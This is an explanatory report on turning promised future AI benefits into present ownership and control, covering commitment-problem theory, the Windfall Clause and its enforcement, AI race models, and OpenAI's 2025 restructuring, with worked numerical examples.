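# Converting Promised Future AI Benefits into Present Ownership Stakes and Shared Control

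## Why later payments are hard to guarantee, and what a present claim changes

AI benefit sharing is the effort to spread the gains from artificial intelligence beyond the companies and countries that build the most capable systems. People with very different aims support it. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, find calls for it in the work of a United Nations advisory body, in remarks by Trump administration officials who want American technology to win markets abroad, and in the stated missions of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers. Many offers to share benefits are deferred promises, in which a company or government commits to sharing the gains once they exist. By then, it may no longer need to keep the commitment. Some proposals and a few working arrangements instead involve present claims, which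 give the recipient something now, such as shares in an AI developer, part-ownership of a joint project, computing power held by a third party, or a seat on a governing board.

A hypothetical case shows why a promise of later payment is hard to guarantee. One country, the leader, is ahead of the rest of the world in AI. Another, the follower, makes the machines the leader needs to produce advanced chips. The leader asks the follower to keep selling it the machines and to stay out of the AI race, and in return promises it a tenth of its future gains from advanced AI. Both governments sign in good faith. Ten years later, the leader's AI systems have designed better machines than the follower's, so the follower no longer has anything the leader wants, and the promised tenth has grown into an enormous sum.

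The leader might still pay, but the follower had to decide ten years earlier, when it still had something to bargain with and could only guess whether the leader would pay.

### Bargains when power is about to shift

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the incentive to break it. The standard account comes from work on war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why two governments that both know war is wasteful would ever fight, since some division of the disputed goods must leave both better off than fighting would.

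One of his answers involves a rising state and a declining one. In each period the rising state demands a share of whatever is in dispute, and the declining state either accepts or fights. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war is modest today and will be much higher tomorrow. Tomorrow it will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, and the declining state will accept. The rising state would promise today to ask for less, since that might prevent an attack, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong. The most it can do is give up everything in dispute for the one period in which it is still weak. If the coming shift in power is large enough, even that does not make up for what the declining state will lose afterwards, so the declining state attacks before the shift happens.

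Nobody in this story lies or misreads anybody. Fearon stresses that the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly, and that the declining state need not expect an attack. What it fears is the peace that it will have to accept. His example is 1914. Russian leaders might have liked to promise Austria restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a deal so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. (He does not claim that this fear alone produced the war.)

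Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict and stated its limit exactly. Two parties divide a stream of income, one unit per period. Neither can bind itself to future divisions, either can use force to lock in part of the stream, force destroys some of it, and the balance of power shifts over time. Write *B* for the present value of the whole stream, *δ* for the weight that both sides give to the next period relative to this one, and *M* for what the rising party could lock in by force next period. The most that the rising party can credibly offer is then

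1 + *δ*(*B* − *M*),

which is all of this period's income plus the discounted remainder after it has secured *M* for itself. If the other party could lock in more than that by fighting now, the bargain fails.

In a made-up example, *δ* is 0.9, so *B* is 10, and fighting destroys a tenth of the income. The declining party would win a war today with a probability of 70%, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3 to it. If the rising party's chance of winning stays at 30%, it can credibly offer up to 7.57, which leaves room for a deal. If its chance jumps to 90%, its best credible offer drops to 2.71, which is too little. The income and the willingness to bargain are the same in both cases. A deal is still possible if the rising party's chance increases to 45%, but not if it reaches 46%. Powell finds that, in general, shifts in power have to be both large and rapid to destroy a bargain, and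 a sudden lead in AI would be such a shift.

The theory of war applies only partly to dividends and contracts. Fearon's states have no authority above them to enforce agreements, whereas a follower that holds a contract with a company can go to court. The commitment problem therefore applies at full strength between states and more weakly inside a country whose courts work, for as long as those courts can make the company obey. Promises made by governments fall somewhere in between. Powell lists the inability of one Congress to bind the next among the reasons a party may be unable to commit itself, which suggests that any benefit resting on ordinary legislation is insecure. The follower also has options other than war: it can withhold supplies, build its own AI, or refuse the deal.

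Patell and Guest (2026) apply the theory to AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, a harder promise to believe than one about money. Two of the obstacles they describe also apply to promises about money. First, incentives that seem strong today may have little effect on a country that powerful AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, intentions change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want different things once great power is within reach, so even a sincere promise made today is weak evidence of how the people who must keep it will act.

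### A small model of the promise

The figures in this model are invented for illustration. *V* is the leader's gains from AI, *s* is the share it has promised to the follower, and *C* is the total cost to the leader of breaking the promise, through lost supplies, lost trade, court judgments, retaliation, a damaged reputation, and trouble with its own voters or staff. The leader pays only while *s* × *V* is no more than *C*. In this example, *s* is 10% and *C* is $500 billion.

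| Leader's gains (*V*) | Promised tenth (*s* × *V*) | Cost of breaking the promise (*C*) | Does the leader pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | $200 billion | $500 billion | Yes |
| $5 trillion | $500 billion | $500 billion | Only just |
| $20 trillion | $2 trillion | $500 billion | No |
| $2 trillion | $200 billion | $150 billion | No |

The promise fails when the gains are very large, which is the case the follower wanted it for. Whatever percentage the two sides agree on, the follower can never collect more than *C*. Suppose that gains of $2 trillion and $20 trillion are equally likely. The promised tenth is worth $1.1 trillion on average on paper, but the follower collects $200 billion half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $100 billion. If the leader instead promised a tenth of the gains with the payment capped at $500 billion, it would keep the promise in both cases,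 and the follower would collect $350 billion on average. The follower may therefore do better by asking for less.

The model crudely treats payment as all or nothing. A real leader might offer a settlement, and a follower able to do $500 billion worth of harm could bargain for something near that sum. The follower would then get a partial payment instead of nothing, but the harm it can do would still limit how much it could collect. Paying in instalments doesn't help much, because a leader that stops paying saves all the remaining instalments at once. If it owes $50 billion a year for twenty years, defaulting before the first payment saves it $1 trillion, before discounting.

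In the last row of the table, *V* is unchanged but *C* has shrunk. Suppose the follower's chip-making machines accounted for $350 billion of the original $500 billion. Once the leader can build its own, it has no reason to keep even the modest promise it would have kept before. Reputation may decay in a similar way. Patell and Guest point out that American voters may not want to punish a government for breaking its word to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gains from it. States also keep their word to one another because they expect to deal with one another again, and a country that has outgrown all the others needs those future dealings less. Capability divergence, in which one company or state pulls so far ahead in AI that others can no longer constrain it, thus raises *V* and lowers *C* at the same time.

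Sources disagree about how far *C* would fall. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives better than even odds that a country which alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would gain an advantage so decisive that no outside penalty could affect it. Patell and Guest are more doubtful that such an advantage is technically possible. They also think that the harm from a ruined reputation would not fall to zero, and that modest assurances are more effective when nobody is sure who will lead or for how long. This is a fair point in favour of promises, because a follower that expects to catch up in five years needs *C* to hold for only five years.

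### What a claim held now can do

A present claim can change this arithmetic in three ways. The simplest is to transfer value before the divergence, while the leader still needs the follower. In the example above, the follower should prefer $150 billion in cash today to a promise nominally worth $1.1 trillion but really worth $100 billion. In Fearon's model, a rising state can have reason to hand over some of the sources of its new strength. He interprets the old diplomatic custom of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* makes a related argument about domestic policy, preferring to spread the opportunity to benefit from AI early rather than redistribute the proceeds afterwards. But the leader can only transfer what it has now, and the large gains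 have not yet arrived. A follower that takes shares and keeps them to capture those gains again depends on later payments.

Another way is to raise *C*. The leader might place assets in escrow with a third party who returns them only if the leader keeps its word. Had the leader in the table deposited $1.5 trillion, breaking the promise would cost it $2 trillion, and it would be just willing to pay the $2 trillion it owed. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising signals because it works even if nobody is outraged by a broken promise. They worry that a deposit a legislature would approve today may be trivial to a country with powerful AI. They suggest, speculatively, depositing things that AI will not make abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, or letting the deposit grow with the economy. Shares in the leader's own AI companies look like a natural candidate because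 their value rises with *V*, but the leader's temptation to disregard them rises with *V* too.

The remaining way is to let someone else decide when to release the payment. Under a bare promise, the leader can default by doing nothing. If a trustee already holds the money, or a court can order its transfer, the leader has to overrule the trustee, seize the deposit or defy the judge to stop the payment. This makes a breach visible and requires more people to cooperate in it, but does not make it impossible. Patell and Guest concede that an aggressive state with powerful AI might simply take the deposit back by force, and they note that a fixed release date gives the leader a reason to behave only until that date.

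### Money, votes and the passwords

A share in a company can combine several rights that can also be held separately. Economic rights entitle an owner to dividends and part of the company's value. Control rights are legal powers to vote, appoint directors or veto decisions. Operational control is the practical ability to direct the staff, computers and AI models, regardless of who holds the legal powers.

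A public fund might own 100 of an AI developer's 1,000 shares but have no votes. The directors could then reinvest all profits for twenty years, leaving the fund without dividends. They could also issue another 1,000 shares to other investors, cutting the fund's stake from 10% to 5%. This dilution doesn't harm the fund if the new investors pay a fair price, because the fund then owns a smaller share of a larger company, but it transfers wealth away from the fund if they pay too little. Votes give some protection against both moves, and a veto gives more. But shareholders exercise control through directors and managers, and a fairly small number of people have the passwords to the data centres and to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI system. Staff ordinarily follow the owners' decisions because they expect courts to back the owners. If the people with the passwords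 refused to comply, the fund could have valid shares and votes but no control over the AI system.

### Sharing wealth and sharing power

Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for sharing AI benefits into three groups: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination (a country's ability to shape the technology rather than merely buy it), and the geopolitical interests of the leading states. They say a leader could share the inputs to AI development, access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds, including equity. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary also titled *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, mention a global fund or an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally. They observe that money leaves recipients free to choose what to do with it but may do little for self-determination.

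Moral arguments for sharing tend to concentrate on material benefits. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They base this claim on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where a person is born, the collective growth of human knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. One of their examples is the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlen family kept secret for more than three generations while women and infants whom the instrument might have saved died in childbirth. They treat the claim to benefit separately from any right to a say in how the technology is governed, though they think people probably have that right too. The two can be cleanly separated in moral philosophy, but in practice recipients with no say have to rely on the goodwill of those who have one. Gabriel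 and Kasirzadeh leave the design of institutions to others.

The geopolitical motive for sharing benefits depends most on credibility. Money given to relieve poverty does good whenever it arrives, even if nobody believed the promise beforehand, but a leader that hopes to calm an AI race by making second place less bad achieves nothing unless its rivals believe the promise now. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (michel, 2024), a forum post on how the United States could use benefit sharing strategically, distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, though it admits the line is blurry. Aid, or monitored access to a model that the owner can switch off, leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, while a veto over the deployment of new systems, or a copy of the weights, shifts it. The post argues that China might never give up its own most advanced AI work for benefits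 alone, since the United States could later keep the technology to itself. It reviews the usual ways to make promises believable, including treaties, inspections, escrow and a record of kept promises, and concedes that all of them may stop working once one side has a decisive lead.

Even if only power can make the promise safe, one reason a leader may refuse to share power is that it must then trust the recipients not to use it to demand more. Fearon describes this problem with concessions that are themselves sources of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to Stalin, largely because the Finns did not trust him not to use the advantage to press for more. An AI leader asked for model weights may reason the same way. Powell shows that the two sides can keep bargaining when each concession shifts the balance of power only a little, and that the danger comes from concessions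 that shift it by a large jump. This suggests that shares, board seats and batches of chips are easier to concede than weights, because a leader can hand them over gradually, while a copied model is transferred all at once and permanently.

Earlier sharing schemes give followers little reason to wait for generosity. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, note that poorer countries have supplied genetic material for medical research but have usually gone without the resulting products, despite several international agreements. They expect AI benefit sharing to entrench American and Chinese power by default, and they want poorer countries to look for bargaining leverage, such as India's importance as a market for AI companies. Dennis and colleagues warn that a provider can coerce a country that has come to depend on a benefit. Access that the provider can revoke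 carries this risk. In late 2025, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues still found, in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, that AI governance lacked systematic mechanisms for sharing benefits.

### Questions to put to any claim

Three questions apply to any arrangement that would replace a promise with something firmer. The first is what the holder has: economic rights, control rights, operational control, or some mixture. The second is who can cancel or shrink the claim, whether through repeal, dilution, a change to the company's charter, or refusal to honor it. The third is who enforces the claim, and whether that enforcer stays independent of the leader as the gap widens.

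The follower in the opening example does badly on every count. It has only a line in an agreement, which the leader can cancel by ignoring it. Only the follower can enforce the agreement, and its only leverage is a machine that the leader will soon be able to build. If it had instead asked for a tenth of the shares in the leader's largest AI company, it would own something it could sell the next day, and the leader would have to break its own company law, in front of every other investor, to take the shares away. But the company, the share register and the courts would all be in the leader's territory, so the follower would depend on the leader's judges to protect its shares.

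## The Windfall Clause: a contract to share future profits

A promise of future benefits is strongest as a contract that a court will enforce. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) outlines such a contract for AI companies. A company that signed it would agree to donate part of its profits if AI ever made them enormous by historical standards, meaning roughly 1% of the world's total economic output in a single year. O'Keefe and colleagues thought profits on that scale unlikely but possible. They wanted the money to help people who lose their work to AI, and to reach countries that a tax in the company's home country would mostly miss.

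Private AI companies would sign the contract voluntarily. The other party would be a "distributor", a body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on for the benefit of humanity. A shorter paper with the same title, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), specifies that the commitment should take effect before any one company has a serious prospect of such profits.

### How much a signatory would owe

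Each year's payment depends on the company's pre-tax profits, including those of its subsidiaries, as a percentage of that year's world output. Measuring profits this way keeps the threshold meaningful if AI makes the whole economy much larger. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch four brackets that work like income tax brackets, and apply them to a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

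| Profits as a share of world output | Rate owed | Company's profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would owe a little under a tenth of its profits. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so the company always keeps more by earning more. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company in the second bracket, and they found no company in history that had reached the third. They included the 1% rate partly because a company that had made small payments for years would find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be legally bound.

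O'Keefe and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration and suggest other designs. A company might owe newly issued nonvoting shares instead of cash, for example through bonds that convert into shares once profits reach windfall levels. The clause therefore gives economic rights at most, and they acknowledge that it leaves control of advanced AI in private hands.

### Why signing would be lawful and cheap

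Directors can't simply give away their shareholders' money. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, courts defer to directors' business judgment but expect corporate gifts to be "reasonable", and they use the tax-deduction ceiling of 10% of taxable income as a guide. A very profitable signatory could owe more than that. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the decision to sign by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare the decision with Facebook's 2005 grant of stock options to Mark Zuckerberg. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, far more than the $100 million at which investors had valued the whole company earlier that year, but the grant was reasonable when Facebook made it.

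The estimate of the expected cost assumes a company has a 1% chance of reaching the profits in the table by 2060 and then owing $488.12 billion every year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, that obligation would cost about $65 billion today if it were certain, or $649 million at a 1% chance. This calculation uses a multiplier of 0.9 for each year of delay; the more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. The $649 million is about 60% more than the most generous corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. In return, the company would get goodwill, easier recruitment and less risk of hostile regulation well before it had to pay anything.

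Delaware's time limit on lawsuits might also protect the contract. Shareholders would normally have three years from signing to challenge it, so a lawsuit filed when the large payments fell due would probably come too late. But no court has ruled on anything like a Windfall Clause, and O'Keefe and colleagues think judges might depart from precedent in such a novel case.

Signing costs more as the windfall becomes more likely. By the same formula, a company with an even chance of reaching those profits in ten years would give up about $850 billion by signing. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive for this reason. Directors can sign cheaply and defend the decision in court only while the windfall looks remote.

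### If the company doesn't pay

If a signatory has reported windfall profits and refuses to pay, a court can calculate what it owes. Enforcement is much harder if the company breaks the contract earlier, for instance by selling the AI system that was about to make the money. Under English law, the usual remedy is damages, a sum meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. For profits that nobody has earned yet, the judge has to estimate the chance that they would have been made, and can ignore that chance entirely as "remote speculation". The distributor would have to prove that a company with ordinary profits was on its way to profits of 1% of world output, and most of the evidence would be in the company's own files.

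Courts can instead order a party to carry out its contract, which is called specific performance. But judges grant it at their discretion and usually refuse when money would be adequate compensation. A Windfall Clause is a promise of money. Judges also won't grant specific performance to a party that gave nothing in return for the promise, or use it to make the company break a later contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a forum post whose author shelved the project in 2023, calls the lack of valuable remedies a real problem with no easy fix and recommends that developers look for a more suitable legal system to govern the contract.

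This is one person's reading of one legal system. O'Keefe and colleagues, who write mainly about American law, are confident that the clause would bind, since American courts often enforce charitable pledges even when the donor gets nothing back. They give far less attention to what a court would order after a breach. If a court can only make the company pay what it already owed, the company may expect to save money by refusing to pay. Suppose it owes the $488 billion from the table, and refusing would cost it another $20 billion in legal fees and lost goodwill. It can then expect to save money by refusing unless it thinks its chance of losing in court is about 96% or higher.

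Better drafting would make the promise easier to enforce. The distributor could provide a service in return for the promise, which would keep specific performance available. The company could promise a special class of shares that nobody can buy elsewhere, since English judges are more willing to order a company to hand over shares of that kind. A panel of experts could value the loss instead of the judge, although the company would presumably push for experts who doubt that AI will ever be so profitable.

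A signatory might also try to move its profits out of reach. O'Keefe and colleagues think lawyers can block the obvious routes. The contract can bind the parent company and count the profits of every subsidiary. Company law prevents directors from paying dividends first and leaving nothing for the distributor, because they must take existing debts into account. If the company sells its AI business to a company that hasn't signed, the sale price counts as profit, so the seller's shareholders lose out unless the buyer pays at least what the business is worth to the seller.

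That last safeguard depends on an honest price. Suppose the managers in the 2060 example believe a division will soon earn trillions, while outsiders value it at $200 billion. The company swaps the division for $200 billion of shares in a buyer that hasn't signed, then gives those shares to its shareholders. If it has little other profit that year, it stays in the first bracket and owes nothing, yet its shareholders still own part of the division. A duty to act in good faith might prohibit this, but according to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, English courts have tended to read such duties narrowly. The post suggests adding specific prohibitions, such as one on transferring certain intellectual property without giving the distributor a day's notice.

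Competition law could also release a developer from the clause. If all the leading developers signed and publicised it, the British competition authority might treat it as an agreement that restricts competition, which would make it void. *England & Wales & Windfalls* considers this unlikely, but notes that a developer about to owe hundreds of billions might gladly accept a fine to escape the obligation.

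The clause also needs someone willing to sue to enforce it. If the beneficiary is humanity, each person's share is too small to justify a lawsuit, and organising billions of claimants would be very difficult. O'Keefe and colleagues would give the contractual right to one or a few distributors, who would have standing and a strong reason to go to court. They suggest the distributor could be a fund run by experts, a trust with every living person as a beneficiary, or a body that finances humanitarian uses of AI. The contract could also make the company pay the distributor's legal fees. Concentrating the right in a few hands creates a new target for bribery or political pressure, so they propose spreading managers across several countries and letting an outside party sue managers who misuse the money.

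The clause works only if courts can enforce it. A company that owed serious money under it would, by definition, be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues list bribing or threatening judges among the ways it might avoid paying. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach, giving distributors access to any AI that would help the company in litigation, and giving them an ownership stake in the company. They concede that a contract cannot guarantee the survival of the rule of law.

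### Would companies join, and would they stay?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used game theory to ask whether competing developers would want to sign. They started from a 2016 model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each company has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. Disaster then follows with probability 1 − *s* and destroys the prize for everyone. A number called enmity, *e*, measures how much the companies hate losing to each other: at 0 they don't mind, and at 1 losing is as bad as disaster. If everyone's capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses

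*s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety once Δ reaches *e*.

Under the clause, the winner gives a share *τ* of the prize to good causes. Winners and losers both value each unit given at 1 − *d*, where *d* is their distaste for the causes. The clause multiplies the value of the prize by 1 − *τd*, but it also multiplies enmity by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*). Lower enmity makes losing less painful, so companies take fewer risks to win.

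Suppose *e* is 0.5, *d* is 0.4 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60% and its expected payoff is 0.4. If both companies have pledged about 71% of the prize, enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader chooses full safety. Its expected payoff rises to 0.71, and its rival's rises from 0.2 to 0.57. The leader gains despite giving away most of the prize because it is much more likely to avoid a disaster.

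Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by joining, and that they are willing to fund causes they like less when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors. To remove the fear of being the only signatory, they suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has joined. They also compare signing the clause before companies know who is ahead with signing it afterwards. Companies usually have at least as much reason to sign afterwards, and Bova and colleagues conclude that early signatories would rarely want to leave.

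This exception is important. If the leader in the example is ahead by 0.4, it would choose a safety level of 0.8 without any clause, and its payoff would be 0.8, compared with 0.71 under the pledge. Once it is ahead by 0.5 or more, it can be fully safe and still win, so anything it gives away is a loss. Bova and colleagues include this case in their derivation, and it is common in their standard example. When two companies have capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the lead is at least 0.5 in about 56% of races. With five companies and an enmity of 1, the leader is far enough ahead to be fully safe in only about 3%. The clause works best in a crowded race and worst after capabilities diverge, when the followers most need the money.

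The model also assumes that the winner pays. A company that stays in the clause during the race decides whether to pay the distributor only after it has won, when the clause can no longer make its victory safer. Bova and colleagues recognise that a winner might be able to disrupt the courts, and argue that companies have a powerful incentive to find a way to commit credibly. But Fearon's rising state has the same incentive and still can't make its promise believable.

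*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the pressure to deploy early disappears if the winner and runner-up share the gains equally, which shows why rivals might care about being paid directly. The paper treats the Windfall Clause as a treaty that guarantees the runner-up a payoff, but under the 2020 proposal the money goes to a distributor for humanity in general, and a losing company has no claim on it.

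### On the day of signing

None of these works names a developer that has signed a Windfall Clause, and the 2025 paper on the race model still refers to it as a suggestion. A company could have signed one by late 2026, but it would have had a strong reason to announce it, since goodwill is most of what a signatory gets in return. The closest precedent that O'Keefe and colleagues cite is OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits, which the company designed for itself.

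They also considered a fund that would immediately buy shares in AI companies and give the public votes and dividends. Companies would get used to it before the stakes became enormous. But the fund would cost far more at the start, directors might fight it off with "poison pills" that make large purchases of shares prohibitively expensive, and Alphabet's share structure would make it impossible to buy meaningful control. The clause avoids these obstacles because it requires almost nothing of companies at first.

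The distributor also receives almost nothing at first. It has a contract, but no shares, no vote, no money in escrow and no collateral to seize if the company defaults. The company can raise money, move abroad or license its best models to others, and the distributor can object only if the contract forbids it. The company owes nothing while its profits stay below 0.1% of world output, so the distributor may have no default to sue over until the company is already among the richest in the world.

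## OpenAI: a nonprofit's claim on future profits becomes a shareholding

From 2019, the nonprofit that founded OpenAI was entitled to all profit above a fixed return to investors, an arrangement close to a Windfall Clause, and its board also controlled the company. In October 2025 the nonprofit gave up its claim to those excess profits and took 26% of the shares. This is the largest conversion so far of a claim on future AI gains into property that the holder could sell.

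### Capped profits, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful mental work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff, so it announced a subsidiary that could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake, with a cap on what each of them could earn (OpenAI, 2019). The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so in TechCrunch's example an investment of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

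OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff. On that forecast, most of the money would have gone to the nonprofit. But according to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, the surplus reached the nonprofit only after early investors and employees had exhausted their caps. A 2023 press report put the nonprofit's ordinary stake until then at about 2%, a figure that a former OpenAI employee and three advocates repeat in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

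The caps could also rise. OpenAI negotiated them separately with each investor, and *The Economist* reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the 100-fold cap by 20% a year from 2025. Ten such increases would bring it to about 619-fold. The early $10 million could then have returned $6.2 billion before the nonprofit received any surplus from it.

This claim was stronger than a Windfall Clause because the nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes, and only those without stakes could vote on payouts to investors and staff. Investors signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even at the expense of their returns. Outsiders therefore could not easily cancel the nonprofit's claim. The board could still trade it away, though, and OpenAI had warned from the start that it might change the arrangement "as the world changes".

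### The board's legal power in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors made the decision, as OpenAI's rules allowed. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had no seat on the board, and the other investors had no vote. Reuters reported three days later that some investors were considering suing the directors.

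Pressure from staff reversed Altman's dismissal before any court could rule on it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and the colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, which the dismissal put at risk. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board.

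The directors had full control rights, and no judge had overruled them. They lost because the people with operational control refused to work for them, and because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and could put those people to work at once. This is only one case, and the directors handled it badly by telling the staff very little about their reasons. A board that had prepared its arguments might have held out. Still, investors with no votes got the outcome they wanted in five days.

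### What the foundation received in 2025

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, proposed in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control. The company would have run its own affairs, and a separate charity would have worked on health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain reports that the charity's stake was then rumoured to be worth about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

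The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities in their states and reviewed the plan for about a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits their "engagement and prompting" for OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in charge. It is harder to tell how much they also raised the nonprofit's stake, because OpenAI's valuation was rising anyway and a group led by Elon Musk, an early funder who had become a competitor, had bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets.

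The final deal made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The table gives the holdings at closing, taken from OpenAI's *Our structure*, and the terms of Microsoft's deal, taken from Fortune (2025).

| Holder | Share at closing | What it has besides ordinary shares |
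|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, about $130 billion | Power to appoint and remove directors, several vetoes, a safety committee, a warrant |
| Microsoft | About 27%, about $135 billion | Rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including AGI |
| Employees, former employees and other investors | 47% | No special rights |

Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until an independent panel confirms that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first. It is no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. Before the deal, Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI had said that the nonprofit would govern AGI. If the foundation wanted to keep an AGI system off the market, it would now have to deal with a shareholder, Microsoft, that has its own rights to the technology.

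The foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from its economic stake and carries the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Under the agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), as long as the foundation holds this stock, the company also needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or material assets, issue more Class N stock, or, with some exceptions, create new shares that can vote on directors. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board.

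On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation's board oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power would be tested only if managers wanted to release a model and the committee didn't. Little is public about the committee's capacity to handle such a dispute. Not For Private Gain notes that an unpublished document from September 2024 defines part of the committee's authority, and doubts that part-time directors without dedicated staff could supervise a company with thousands of employees.

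The foundation can also use the company's research, models and staff free of charge where it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what the foundation needs, its board decides. Few shareholders have a comparable right, and it should become more valuable as the models improve.

However, seven of the foundation's eight directors at closing, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. One more foundation director was to leave the company's board by October 2026. If these directors think of themselves mainly as directors of the company, the foundation's power to replace them is a weak check on them and might mainly protect them from shareholders. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report that in February 2025 OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence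 against a hostile takeover by Musk.

Other shareholders can remove directors with a two-thirds shareholder vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation appoints the replacements.

### What each claim would pay

How much the public gave up depends on the total that investors and employees could have collected under their caps. OpenAI had not published the current caps when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal, so the table below uses two hypothetical totals, $2 trillion and $10 trillion. It assumes that the company eventually pays out its full value, and that the nonprofit would have received 2% of the payouts until the others reached their caps, and everything after that. It leaves out the warrant.

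| Value of the company | Old claim, caps total $2 trillion | Old claim, caps total $10 trillion | New claim, 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $3 trillion | $100 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $18 trillion | $10 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

At the October 2025 valuation (first row), the shares are worth thirteen times as much as the old claim. The old claim becomes worth more once the company's value passes about $2.7 trillion if the caps total $2 trillion, or about $13.5 trillion if they total $10 trillion. In the bottom row, with the lower caps, Microsoft, the staff and the other investors would have collected $2 trillion under the old rules, compared with $14.8 trillion under the new ones.

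The warrant should narrow this gap, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much, because OpenAI describes the amount only as "significant additional equity". The foundation receives the extra shares if the share price after 15 years is more than ten times its October 2025 level. The company would then be worth at least $5 trillion, and more if it has issued new shares in the meantime. The warrant is therefore itself a deferred claim, due around 2040. To match the old claim at $20 trillion, it would have to raise the foundation's stake to 50% with the higher caps, or 90% with the lower ones.

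### Dilution

The foundation's 26% stake can shrink when OpenAI issues new shares. The company sells shares to help pay for its computers, and the vetoes in the California agreement do not cover ordinary sales of shares that carry no vote on directors. If the company has 1,000 shares and the foundation owns 260, selling 111 new shares to investors, about 10% of the enlarged total, reduces the foundation's stake to 23.4%. A second sale of the same proportion reduces it to about 21.1%. Granting shares to a government would also reduce the foundation's stake, and the company might receive little or no cash in return.

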